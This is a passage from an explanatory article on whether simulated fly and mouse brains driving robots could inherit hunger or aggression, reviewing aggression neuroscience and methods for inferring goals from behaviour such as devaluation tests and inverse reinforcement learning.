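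According to Playground.ru, Wormuth himself warns that there is no evidence that the model learns to survive longer, and that an earlier version failed its conditioning tests. A conditioning test checks whether the model has learned to associate punishment with a particular stimulus. For example, a simulation that is punished whenever it sees a red square should later avoid red squares but not blue ones. Punishment with no square on the screen should not make it avoid red squares.

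Playground.ru doesn't explain the failure, but either of two faults seen in other simulations could cause it. If signals from the simulated light receptors die out before reaching the mushroom body, as in *Fly Rig Anatomy*, the punishment has no visual activity there to act on. If runaway activity keeps most of the mushroom body's cells firing, as in Minnick's unmodified network, punishment changes the same connections whatever is on the screen.

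If the next version does learn, the character might turn away from pictures that had preceded damage. That would be real learned avoidance, but not a drive to stay alive, because the stimulus marks the moment when the character loses health, whereas a drive would depend on how much health is left. Doom already tracks remaining health, and the character normally starts with 100 points. With a set point of 100, a character with 60 points would have a drive of 40 under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, and a medical kit worth 25 points would earn a reward of 25. At full health, the same kit would earn nothing. A network that learned from this signal could come to look for medical kits when the character was badly hurt and ignore them otherwise.

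Even then, the network would be protecting a number in a game. Wormuth would have chosen the number, its set point and the events that change it. A different programmer could reverse a sign and make the same network seek damage.

### How to add a drive

To give a simulated fly hunger, a builder would have to add a store of energy that movement uses up and food refills. Some simulated neurons would have to respond to the level of the store and change how other neurons respond to food, for minutes or hours rather than milliseconds. Eating would have to reverse the change.

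Part of this would be easy to build. Muñoz Arias already counts the body's energy use, and a few lines of code could subtract it from an energy store. A crude hunger signal would be almost as simple. The encoder could make the sugar-sensing neurons fire at 200 Hz times the empty fraction of the store, so they would fire at 100 Hz when it is half empty and not at all when it is full. To make the fly search for food as well, the builder could multiply its odour signals and walking speed by the same fraction.

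Copying the fly's own hunger is much harder. A connectome doesn't show which cells have receptors for hugin or short neuropeptide F, how many receptors they have, or how far each peptide spreads. Modellers would have to combine the connectome with measurements of receptors and of living flies in different states.

The crude version of hunger would be enough to affect a robot. The battery would naturally serve as its energy store, and a low charge would make the robot approach whatever its encoder treats as food. If the builder had used the sight of a hand as the food signal, the robot would pursue hands more persistently as its battery ran down. It would be seeking energy, but people might find this menacing, and a heavy robot could hurt someone.

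No published simulation of a whole fly brain appears to have had a hunger drive by late November 2026. Muñoz Arias lists neuromodulation and learning among the things his model lacks. Minnick and colleagues list neuromodulation and spontaneous activity among the things missing from theirs. They suggest adding the missing pieces one at a time and repeating the same tests after each. These pieces include realistic background activity, electrical synapses, and reinforcement from the network's own dopamine neurons instead of the experimenter.

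Worm modellers have gone slightly further with a much smaller nervous system. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) presents software that lets users add channels that respond to tyramine, a neuromodulator that worms release when they flee. A revised table of which connections excite and which inhibit lets users specify where tyramine acts. To model a drive, they would also need a tyramine level that rises and falls with the worm's condition.

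## What makes an animal attack, and would a simulation inherit it?

Aggressiveness is an internal state, like hunger, but experimenters can trigger it in a living animal within seconds by stimulating a few neurons. That makes inherited aggression a more serious possibility than inherited hunger, because those neurons are in the wiring maps and a programmer can stimulate a simulated neuron with a line of code.

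### Starting a fight between flies

A male fly's main attack is the lunge, in which he rears up on his hind legs and slams his front legs down on a rival. Males also box, tussle and threaten with their wings, while females mostly butt heads and shove. Much of this is innate. Males need the male form of a gene called *fruitless* to fight normally, and they fight more like females when large groups of their neurons are made genetically female. Experience matters too, since males kept in groups hardly fight at all.

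Hoopfer, Jung and colleagues used such peaceful males to look for neurons that start fights (*P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression*, 2015). They bred 3,038 lines of flies, each with a heat-sensitive channel in a different set of neurons, and warmed pairs of males to activate those neurons. The heat disrupted flies from 815 lines too much for them to interact, but in 19 of the other lines the males fought more. Males from three of those 19 lines also courted more. The neurons these three lines had in common were P1 neurons, which only males have and which earlier research had linked to courtship. Activating 8 to 10 P1 neurons on each side of the brain was enough to make the males lunge.

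The stimulated males attacked without provocation, lunging just as often at ordinary males that never fought back. The effect also outlasted the stimulation. In another experiment, the team separated two males with an opaque barrier, used light to activate their P1 neurons for one minute, and removed the barrier ten minutes later. By then the flies' behavior had looked normal for at least five minutes, but once they met, they fought much more than unstimulated flies.

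The strength of the stimulation affected what the males did. Pulses of light at 10 or 20 per second increased lunging, mostly after the light went off. At 30 or more per second the males extended a wing to sing, as they do when courting, and fought only when the light stopped. They also often stood still during strong stimulation.

P1 neurons work together with a few neurons that release the peptide tachykinin. When Hoopfer's team silenced these tachykinin neurons, P1 stimulation produced far fewer lunges. But nobody has shown that a male needs P1 to fight. The team could not block natural aggression by silencing or destroying P1 neurons, so the fly may have other routes to the same behaviour.

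Female fruit flies also have neurons that promote aggression. Chiu, Robie and colleagues (2025) compared two types, aIPg and pC1d, in *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*. Stimulating aIPg with light for about 30 seconds made females more aggressive when they met ten minutes later. In preliminary tests, the effect was gone after 30 minutes. Stimulating pC1d alone provoked fighting only while the light was on, but when the team also stimulated a third type, pC1e, the fighting continued after the light went off. Stimulating pC1e alone had no effect. A builder who chose a female brain map to make a robot peaceful would therefore still be copying neurons that can trigger fighting.

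### Mice that attacked a glove

Earlier experiments on mammals used electric current to stimulate the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that regulates basic functions such as feeding and mating. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, a review, reports that this caused aggression in animals including cats, rats and monkeys, as well as chickens. The current also activates fibres that pass through the region, so these experiments could not show exactly which cells were responsible.

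*Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (Lin, Boyle and colleagues, 2011) used light to activate cells in the VMHvl, a part of the hypothalamus about 0.7 mm long in mice. The researchers put a light-sensitive channel into the cells and implanted an optical fibre to deliver the light. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but 11 of 16 did when the light came on, usually within four or five seconds.

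| Target | Mice that attacked when it was still | Mice that attacked when it moved |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetized mouse | 6 of 10 | All |
| Inflated glove | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

These results are the best evidence that an attack circuit can make an animal attack something it did not evolve to fight. Hashikawa's review adds that activating similar cells made even castrated males and males with a defective sense of smell attack more, so strong stimulation can override the usual need for hormones and odours.

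The light did not always trigger an attack. With no intruder in the cage, it caused no obvious change except some extra exploring. Before a male had mounted a female, stimulation made him attack her in over 80% of trials. During intercourse the same light often failed to do so, although light four times as strong still made five of seven mice attack. Mice froze or fled instead of attacking when at least as many of the light-sensitive cells were in neighbouring parts of the hypothalamus as in the target area.

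Lin and colleagues also tested whether natural attacks depend on these cells. They gave 33 mice a channel that silences neurons in response to a drug. After receiving the drug, the mice took longer to attack and spent less time attacking, and a quarter of them never attacked. The effect had worn off eight days later.

### How a brain stays aggressive

Stimulating the VMHvl causes attacks, but few of its neurons are active only during attacks. Lin and colleagues recorded 43 neurons that fired more in the presence of another male, and just five of them responded only during attacks. The aggressive state seems to exist in the combined activity of many cells.

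Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for it there. They fitted a mathematical model to recordings from two earlier studies of VMHvl neurons in six mice during encounters with other mice. The model summarizes the activity of all the recorded neurons at any moment with seven or eight numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in an abstract space, and the point moves as the neurons' activity changes.

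When the point is pushed, in most directions it soon returns to where it was, but in one direction it stays almost where the push left it. The resting places therefore form a line, called a line attractor. Similarly, a marble in a level gutter rolls back down if it is nudged up the side, but stops somewhere new if it is nudged along the gutter. The point's position along the line can store a quantity, in this case probably how aggressive the mouse is.

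The mouse's line attractor is only approximate, because the gutter slopes slightly. Without new input, the position $x$ decays as

$$x(t) = x(0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Nair and colleagues estimated $\tau$ at more than 100 seconds during the periods when attacks were most likely. If $\tau$ is 100 seconds, 55% of the state remains after a minute. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average position was 0.30 while the mice sniffed each other, 0.66 while they mounted to assert dominance, and 0.82 while they attacked. Mice with a larger $\tau$ were also more aggressive.

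A model fitted to recordings cannot show whether these neurons maintain the state themselves or only reflect activity elsewhere. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by stimulating chosen cells. The mice could not fight because their heads were fixed under a microscope, but watching other mice fight moved their neural activity along a similar line. The team then removed the other mice and activated five neurons that contributed strongly to the line, for two seconds at a time with 20-second breaks. Activity moved further along the line with each of the first three pulses and did not fall back to its starting level between them. Activating five neurons that belonged to a different direction moved activity off the line, but it soon returned. None of this changed the mice's visible behaviour, so activity on this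 line does not by itself amount to an attack.

For anyone planning to simulate a mouse, the most useful result concerns how the network holds its position. In the computer models that Vinograd and colleagues tried, dense connections among the neurons and slow chemical transmission matched the data best. A simplified equation suggests why the speed matters. Suppose that the neurons' activity fades with a time constant $\tau_0$, while connections among them feed back a fraction $w$ of it:

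$$\tau_0\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + wx \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau = \frac{\tau_0}{1-w}$$

The table shows the feedback needed for a state with $\tau = 100$ s. The 20 ms value is the membrane time constant in Shiu and colleagues' fly model, and the 10 s value is assumed for a slow chemical signal.

| $\tau_0$ | Feedback needed, $w$ | $\tau$ if $w$ is 1% too low | $\tau$ if $w$ is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
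| 20 ms | 0.9998 | 2 s | Runaway activity |
| 10 s | 0.9 | 92 s | 110 s |

If a network has only fast signals, a tiny error in the strength of its connections makes its activity either die out almost at once or never settle. Synapse counts have errors much larger than 1%. So a simulation that copies the wiring but leaves out slow chemical signals is unlikely to reproduce a lasting aggressive state, although it might well produce runaway activity that resembles one.

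### Aggression and sex differences in the wiring

Male and female flies fight differently, so comparing their connectomes is one way to locate their aggression circuits. Among the cell types that both sexes have, Berg and colleagues found 8,069 with the same form in each sex and 138 with different forms. The table also includes the types that only one sex has, and percentages for the central brain from the preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*.

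| Measure | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types that only this sex has | 289 | 71 |
| Neurons that only this sex has | 3.4% | 1% |
| Connections that differ from the other sex | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Neurons that differ in form or connections | 17.9% | 7.8% |

The aggression neurons also differ between the sexes. Many P1 types belong to the group of densely connected neurons with the highest concentration of male-specific cells. That group shares at least 1,000 synapses with each of the twelve other groups rich in such cells. The tachykinin neurons, aIPg and pC1d differ too, but the sensory neurons and the neurons that drive the muscles are largely the same. Males and females therefore seem to fight differently mainly because of the neurons between the senses and the muscles, which is the part a brain simulation copies.

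The percentages do not measure aggression, because the same male-specific groups also control courtship. The preprint also compares only one male with one complete female brain and part of another, and its method deliberately leaves out many doubtful differences. Some sex differences do not appear in the wiring at all. The connections of one neuron type, LHPV6q1, look the same in both sexes, but its electrical properties differ, including how often it fires without input.

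### A male fly on wheels

Suppose a builder runs the male map with Shiu and colleagues' neuron model, connects the simulation to a two-wheeled robot with a camera, and then makes the simulated P1 neurons fire 20 times a second for a minute. This stimulation seems the closest equivalent to the experiment that made living males lunge.

The P1 neurons would probably stay silent unless the builder arranged for something to activate them. In living flies, they respond to pheromones and to the sight of other flies. One male pheromone, cVA, promotes aggression between males, and males lunge less at a rival that lacks the usual pheromones on its skin. Males also fight only when there is something to compete for, such as food or a female. A camera can't detect pheromones, so the builder would have to choose which targets trigger the pheromone signals, for example by programming the encoder to activate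 the cVA-sensing neurons whenever a red shirt is in view.

Some natural triggers would fail even with a perfect encoder. In the living male, courtship song appears to excite P1 indirectly, by activating vPN1 neurons, which inhibit the mAL neurons that inhibit P1. The preprint suggests that this circuit may switch males between courtship and aggression. The standard model has no resting activity, so vPN1 would have no mAL activity to suppress and P1 would not respond.

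Direct stimulation avoids that problem, but its effect would probably not last. An input affects a single model neuron for only about a tenth of a second, while a living male stays aggressive for more than ten minutes. Hoopfer and colleagues saw no sign that P1 neurons stay active that long. They suggest that the state might persist through a slow neuromodulator, neurons that keep exciting one another, or changes inside single cells. A wiring-only model could reproduce only the mutual excitation between neurons.

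Chiu and colleagues tested one such loop in females. The aIPg neurons excite one another and have strong two-way connections with pC1d, so both types were good candidates for sustaining aggression. But neither stayed active after stimulation, and silencing pC1d did not shorten the aggression that aIPg started. Other loops might still maintain the state, and males may differ from females, but copying this wiring does not seem to be enough to sustain aggression. If the simulated male did stay active for ten minutes, the builder should stimulate unrelated neurons as a comparison. If those neurons set off the same activity, the cause is probably the runaway fault found in other fly simulations.

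While the stimulation lasts, the activity has to reach the descending neurons. It may die out on the way, because a neuron's response in these models depends on what share of its input synapses comes from the active cells. The tachykinin neurons would be a weak point, because the model can represent their synapses but not the slow effects of the peptide they release.

The maps link descending neurons to courtship better than to any other male behaviour. The preprint traces visual pathways to DNa02 and aSP22, which help a male steer in pursuit and court, and identifies two others, pIP10 and pMP2, that control song. *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* also concentrates on reproductive behaviour, analysing in detail the circuits for courtship, song and the extrusion of the female's ovipositor, her egg-laying organ. A builder who wanted a wheeled robot to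 lunge would have to decide which descending neurons should trigger the movement.

Suppose instead that the decoder uses the same neurons as Eon's, with oDN1 for speed and DNa02 for turning. If P1 activity raised the firing of oDN1, the robot would drive faster. If it raised DNa02 more on the left, the robot would turn left. The song neurons would have no effect, because the decoder doesn't read them. The robot could also stop instead of attacking, because strong P1 stimulation makes living males stop and sing. Absolute firing rates in these models are unreliable, so 20 spikes a second in the simulation might correspond to either weak or strong stimulation in a fly.

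How hard the robot hits something depends on the decoder's settings. If each spike per second of oDN1 adds 1 cm/s, a rate of 50 Hz moves the robot at 0.5 m/s, and a 5 kg robot has about 0.6 J of kinetic energy. If the builder sets it to 10 cm/s, the same spikes produce 5 m/s and about 63 J. A living fly's nerve cord would turn its aggressive state into a movement suited to hitting another fly, whereas the decoder turns it into speed. Giving the robot six legs would not restore the lunge, since Muñoz Arias's simulated fly could not stand without an added controller.

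In none of the results from Shiu's team, Minnick's team, Muñoz Arias or Eon Systems does a simulated fly attack anything.

 

The Doom character shoots only because Alex Wormuth assigned some of the network's activity to the trigger. Qubit reports that the dopamine cells his program uses as a punishment signal also regulate aggression in real flies, but they don't do so in the game, so being shot does not make the character more aggressive. The preprint on the male map describes simulating the effects of sex differences as work for the near future.

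A first test of aggression would be fairly easy. Researchers could stimulate the P1 neurons in the male map at several rates, check whether the tachykinin neurons and particular descending neurons respond, and repeat the runs with shuffled wiring. A positive result would show that the wiring carries the signal, but whether the signal produces an attack would still depend on the nerve cord and the body.

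### Could a person be the target?

A fly's visual system measures the angle an object takes up, so a distant person can look as big as a nearby fly. A fly 2.5 mm long seen from 1 cm away takes up the same angle as a 1.7 m person seen from 6.8 m, or an 18 cm hand seen from 72 cm. Male flies have visual pathways that mainly cover the area straight ahead and probably help them follow other flies. If the encoder feeds those pathways correctly, the robot might turn towards a distant person or a nearby hand.

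As the person came closer, they would stop resembling a fly. Someone 1.7 m tall fills about 80 degrees of the view from 1 m away, and the growing image would activate the looming detectors, which normally trigger escape. With the threshold in *Fly Rig Anatomy*, the detectors would start responding when a person approaching at 1 m/s was about 7 m away, which is roughly where that person looks the size of a fly. The simulated brain would then receive signals for both pursuit and escape, and the decoder would determine which of them moved the wheels.

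People are only partly protected by not smelling like male flies. Removing a rival's pheromones reduced lunging in Hoopfer's experiment, but strong stimulation can make a mouse attack a glove. The mice were more likely to attack the glove when it moved, and a person standing near a robot usually moves. A copied attack circuit could therefore make a robot attack a person, if the circuit worked and something activated it strongly enough. The robot would be responding to size, movement and position, and would have no reason to treat its maker differently from another moving object.

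### What changes with a mouse

A faithful simulation of a mouse would be more worrying than one of a fly, because mice in the experiments attacked a wider range of targets and a mouse's aggressive state can build up over an encounter. With a suitable robot body, the simulation might become more aggressive each time someone disturbed it and stay that way for a minute or more after that person left, so the next person to arrive could meet a robot already close to attacking.

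No such simulation exists, and a wiring map alone would not be enough to make one, because the relevant cells in the VMHvl, a part of the hypothalamus, also carry receptors for sex hormones. *Scalable control of mounting and attack by Esr1+ neurons* identifies a subset of these cells by their oestrogen receptor and reports that stimulating them more strongly takes a mouse from sniffing to mounting to attack. Female mice need the same type of cell to fight, according to *Esr1+ cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus control female aggression*, so simulating a female would not be a safe choice either.

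Unlike people who keep mice, builders of a mouse simulation could completely and permanently silence chosen neurons, such as those that promote attack. The VMHvl has about 2,000 of these neurons on each side. In Lin's experiment, silencing many of the region's neurons reduced attacks without impairing the mice's coordination or their mounting of females. Three quarters of the mice still attacked, perhaps because the treatment missed some cells. A program could set the output of every cell to zero. This is less certain to work in a simulated fly, because silencing P1 neurons has not stopped males from fighting.

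## Can a goal be inferred from what a simulated brain does?

A robot that drives at people because of a copied attack circuit could look the same on video as a robot that has decided to hurt somebody. Telling them apart matters because a robot with a goal might try another way to reach its victim if the first fails. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to work out when behaviour is enough to show that something has a goal.

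### Two sensors and two wheels

In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg published *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments about simple machines that appear to have feelings. One of his vehicles has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor drives one motor, which turns faster when the sensor receives more light.

Suppose that a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor receives more light. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings towards the lamp. It also speeds up as the light gets brighter, until it hits the lamp. For wheels a distance $b$ apart, with speeds $v_L$ and $v_R$, the rate of turning to the left is

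$$\omega = \frac{v_R - v_L}{b}$$

The table is for wheels 10 cm apart and light that produces a speed of 12 cm/s from the left sensor and 10 cm/s from the right.

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed | 12 cm/s | 10 cm/s | Turns right, 11 degrees a second | Afraid of the lamp |
| Crossed | 10 cm/s | 12 cm/s | Turns left, 11 degrees a second | Attacking the lamp |

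Swapping two plugs changes a vehicle's behavior from apparent fear of a lamp to apparent aggression toward it, although neither version has a memory or any representation of the lamp. The Strandbeest's decoder also outputs two motor speeds, so a builder who mixed up left and right could make a simulated fly chase the things its wiring would steer it away from.

People see motives in even simpler things. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, and viewers commonly saw the larger triangle as a bully. This tendency probably helps explain why people saw the robot malfunctions described earlier as attacks. An onlooker's impression that a robot is angry is therefore very weak evidence that it is.

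### Goals that predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter standard, based on prediction instead of appearance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) summarizes two of his ways of explaining a system. The physical stance predicts the system's behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. On Dennett's view, a system really has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts its behaviour well.

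A falling stone does badly by this standard. Saying that it wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict easily. A program that plays the board game Go does much better. Orseau and his coauthors give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically would take an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of what it does.

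One objection is that a thermostat passes too, since "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts when the heating will come on. Dennett accepted this and called the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and his coauthors consider it a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as a description that mentions a goal.

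If thermostats have goals, then having a goal is no reason for alarm. The same applies to Braitenberg's crossed vehicle, in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Saying that the vehicle "wants to reach the lamp" predicts its path about as well as the wiring does, until somebody covers the left sensor. The right wheel then stops, and the vehicle circles to the right for as long as the other sensor receives light. Someone who knows the wiring can predict the circle, while someone who knows only the supposed goal would expect the vehicle to keep trying to reach the lamp. To judge danger, we need to know whether the goal still predicts the behaviour after something changes.

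### Spoiling the reward

In one test, animal psychologists change how much an animal values a result and then check whether the animal still acts to get it. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, researchers including Adams and Dickinson began using this test in the 1980s. Bouton's 2021 review, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual procedure.

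Rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. In separate sessions, the experimenter gives one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rats ill, so they come to dislike the pellets. A control group receives the same pellets and injections on different days. Both groups can then press the lever again, but no pellets arrive.

Withholding the pellets matters because otherwise the rat could learn that pressing now produces something nasty. Without them, it has a reason to press less only if it remembers what the lever used to produce and no longer wants it. If it does press less, psychologists call its pressing goal-directed. A rat that still presses as often as before, even though it would refuse a pellet, is acting out of habit.

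*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version of the test that Balleine and Dickinson used, with two actions and two rewards. An animal learns, for example, to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, and then has its fill of one reward. If it then avoids only the action that produced that reward, tiredness or a general loss of hunger alone can't explain the change. In a related test, the experimenter delivers the reward whether or not the animal presses the lever. The animal then presses less, which suggests that it had learned that pressing caused the reward.

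The same movement can be goal-directed in one rat and habitual in another. In experiments by Bouton's group, rats could earn pellets by pressing only during a 30-second tone. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 training sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, though other procedures can create a habit after about 360. Whether a habit formed depended on how predictable the reward was. Rats formed a habit when every tone brought a pellet, but their pressing stayed goal-directed when only half the tones did. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the result is certain.

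Researchers still use the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes of free access to a flavoured drink before they could press a lever. Mice with limited training pressed less if the free drink was the flavour they had earned by pressing during training than if it was a different one.

### The same test on a simulated fly

Suppose a builder puts a simulated fly in an arena with two coloured pads. Walking onto the blue pad produces sugar, and walking onto the green pad produces yeast. Once the fly has learned to visit both, the builder moves it somewhere else and gives it sugar while stimulating the dopamine neurons that signal punishment. The builder then removes both foods and their smells from the arena and puts the fly back.

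| What controls the fly | What it does with food | What it does in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar | Shows no learned preference for either pad |
| Habit | Approaches both pads because doing so used to bring food | Visits both pads as before |
| Goal-directed action | Approaches each pad because it expects a particular food there | Avoids the blue pad but still visits the green one |

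The model of Shiu and colleagues has reflexes at most, because its connections are fixed and so it could not learn what either pad produces. The learning rule in Minnick's simulation can teach a fly to avoid an odour, but that is not enough to pass the test, because the rule changes the response to the odour itself. If the smell of sugar lingered on the blue pad, the simulated fly might turn away from the smell and appear goal-directed without having learned that the pad led to sugar.

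A crude hunger signal could also mislead the builder. If an energy store controls the fly's walking speed and its response to food, filling the store with sugar makes the fly visit the blue pad less. If that were the only pad, the fly would appear to be goal-directed and to no longer want sugar. Adding a green pad would reveal a general loss of appetite, because the fly would visit that pad less too.

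It is unclear whether a living fly would pass. *Ingestion of artificial sweeteners leads to caloric frustration memory in Drosophila* reports that flies can learn to devalue a food. Starved flies ate L-glucose, a sugar that tastes sweet but doesn't nourish them, for one minute. The next day, the experimenters paired an odour with the same sugar, and these flies remembered the odour less well than flies that had not eaten L-glucose the day before. Eating ordinary glucose beforehand had no such effect. But the flies ate the L-glucose before they learned about the odour, so the experiment does not show that they would give up an action they had already learned.

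Flies can also keep to one direction for a long time. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* reports this behavior in tethered flies in virtual reality. The "goal" is a preferred heading, like a setting on an autopilot, and a fly can keep to it without expecting anything at the end of the journey. A perfect emulation of a fly might fail the devaluation test because the original fly would fail it too.

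### Working backwards to a reward

The devaluation test works best when the experimenter knows what the animal might want. When nobody knows, researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning. This method starts with recorded behaviour and finds a reward that would make it sensible, rather than starting with a reward and finding behaviour that earns it.

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) applied inverse reinforcement learning to the roundworm *C. elegans* in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. Worms raised with food at a certain temperature later seek out that temperature, while worms starved at that temperature avoid it. The team raised worms at 20 °C, put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour.

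They described a worm's state $s$ by the temperature it felt and how fast that temperature was changing. They then assumed that the worm moves to a new state $s'$ with probability

$$\pi(s' \mid s) \propto P(s' \mid s)\, e^{v(s')}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the worm would end up in $s'$ if it crawled without steering, and $v$ is the value of being there. If two states are equally likely without steering, and one has a value higher by 1, the worm goes to the higher-value state about 2.7 times as often. The method searches for the values that best fit the recorded tracks.

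For fed worms, the most desirable state was 20 °C with no change in temperature. Worms that were colder or warmer than this favoured movements that brought them closer to it. The method also detected the worms' known tendency to crawl along lines of constant temperature. Starved worms moved away from 20 °C and seemed to use only the temperature, not how fast it was changing. When Yamaguchi's team simulated worms that followed the values inferred from fed ones, they gathered around 20 °C as the real ones had.

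That is a good result, especially because fed and starved worms have essentially the same wiring. But the researchers had to choose which quantities a worm cares about, assume that it balances reward against the effort of steering, and require similar states to have similar values. The method also doesn't test whether the animal has a goal at all. Applied to Braitenberg's crossed vehicle, it would presumably indicate that the vehicle values bright light.

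More recent versions allow the reward to change. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) analysed ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth with 127 positions for seven hours. Water was available at one end, at most once every 90 seconds. The model explained the mice's movements with three "intentions", which amounted to getting water, going home and exploring. The researchers chose three partly because adding more hardly improved the predictions. An intention here is only a reward that applies for a while, so finding one does not show that a mouse has committed to a plan.

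Researchers can check an inferred reward against independent measurements from the brain. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from mice exploring an arena freely, with nothing to earn. The average inferred reward correlated at about 0.3 with the average changes in the animals' dopamine. This suggests that the inferred rewards reflect something real in the mice, but the correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

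### Three explanations for a bruised ankle

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that an animal is roughly rational, meaning that it tends to do what earns it more reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without that assumption. They describe an agent's complete behaviour as a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives its action in every situation. To explain the policy, an observer needs both a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns the reward into actions:

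$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose that whenever a person's ankle is in front of a robot, the robot rams it, although it could stop or turn away. The table lists three explanations and the reward each assigns to each action.

| Explanation | Ram | Stop | Turn away | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Exactly anti-rational agent | −1 | 0 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
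| Fixed reflex | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always rams, whatever the rewards |

In the table, the rational robot wants to hit ankles, the anti-rational robot hates hitting them but always does what it likes least, and the reflex robot wants nothing. All three ram the ankle every time. Watching the robot in more situations does not show which explanation is right, because an observer can extend each one to cover whatever the robot does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

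The ambiguity matters in practice if an engineer, hoping to make the robot more sensible, replaces its planner with a perfectly rational one and leaves the rewards alone. The robot that wanted to hit ankles would get better at it, perhaps by waiting behind a door. The anti-rational robot would stop hitting them. The reflex robot, which has no reward for anything, would have no reason to prefer hitting ankles to stopping.

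Choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the robot's goal, because all three explanations in the table are about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Anyone who has a program for the robot's behaviour can produce each row of the table by adding a few lines. For the reflex, the program just repeats the behaviour. For the rational agent, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the robot does. For the anti-rational agent, it also reverses two signs.

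The result is worse for people, because a sensible explanation of a person's behavior would include both real preferences and the particular biases that stop the person from acting on them. That takes a lot of extra information, so the explanation with the shortest program is likely to be an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple in any reasonable programming language, but they only argue informally that the sensible ones are not.

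The reflex explanation would be absurd for a person, but it may well be correct for a robot with an untrained fly simulation. We have reason to believe it because we know how the model works, which we did not learn from watching the robot.

### Adding assumptions and changing the world

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely. People must rely on such assumptions all the time, since they often agree about what other people want.

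For the ankle robot, we can rule out almost all exactly anti-rational agents if we assume, reasonably, that the agent came from evolution or from training that rewards success. An agent that always chose the worst action would fail at everything it needed to do, so neither process would produce one. A programmer could still create one by accidentally reversing a sign, so it is worth reading the code.

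If we assume that an agent is approximately rational, experiments can quickly narrow down its possible goals. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that picks the most informative environments for observing an agent. In one test, the method chose from 100 random mazes, each with 49 positions, in which the agent earned a reward for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. It inferred the reward as well from 20 journeys through mazes it had selected as from 100 journeys through mazes taken in turn.

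The method often selected mazes in which the agent could not reach any of the goals. If the agent then wanders evenly around an open maze, no other place attracts it. An experimenter could similarly put a sheet of clear plastic between the ankle robot and the ankle. A simple reflex would probably make the robot drive into the plastic repeatedly, while a robot that wanted to reach the ankle might look for a way round.

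A sceptic could still say that the detour is part of a longer reflex, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would allow that explanation. But a robot with built-in detours around every obstacle would be as dangerous as one that wanted to hit ankles, so how it responds when its surroundings change matters more for safety than which explanation is true.

### Agents and devices

Several researchers have turned the question of whether something has a goal into a calculation. Orseau's team asked how well two kinds of explanation fit the path of a triangle moving around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. A "device" follows a table that gives its next move for each combination of its last move and what is directly in front of it. An "agent" usually takes the shortest path to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

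$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{P(\text{path} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{path} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{path} \mid \text{device})}$$

The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
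| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

The odds that an agent produced the straight path are $e^{6.85}$, or about 940 to 1. The slow path also points to an agent, because a device would be unlikely to reach such an awkward place at all. The rule "turn right at a wall" explains a wall-follower's behaviour better than a desire to avoid walls does, although the wall-follower may appear to have that desire.

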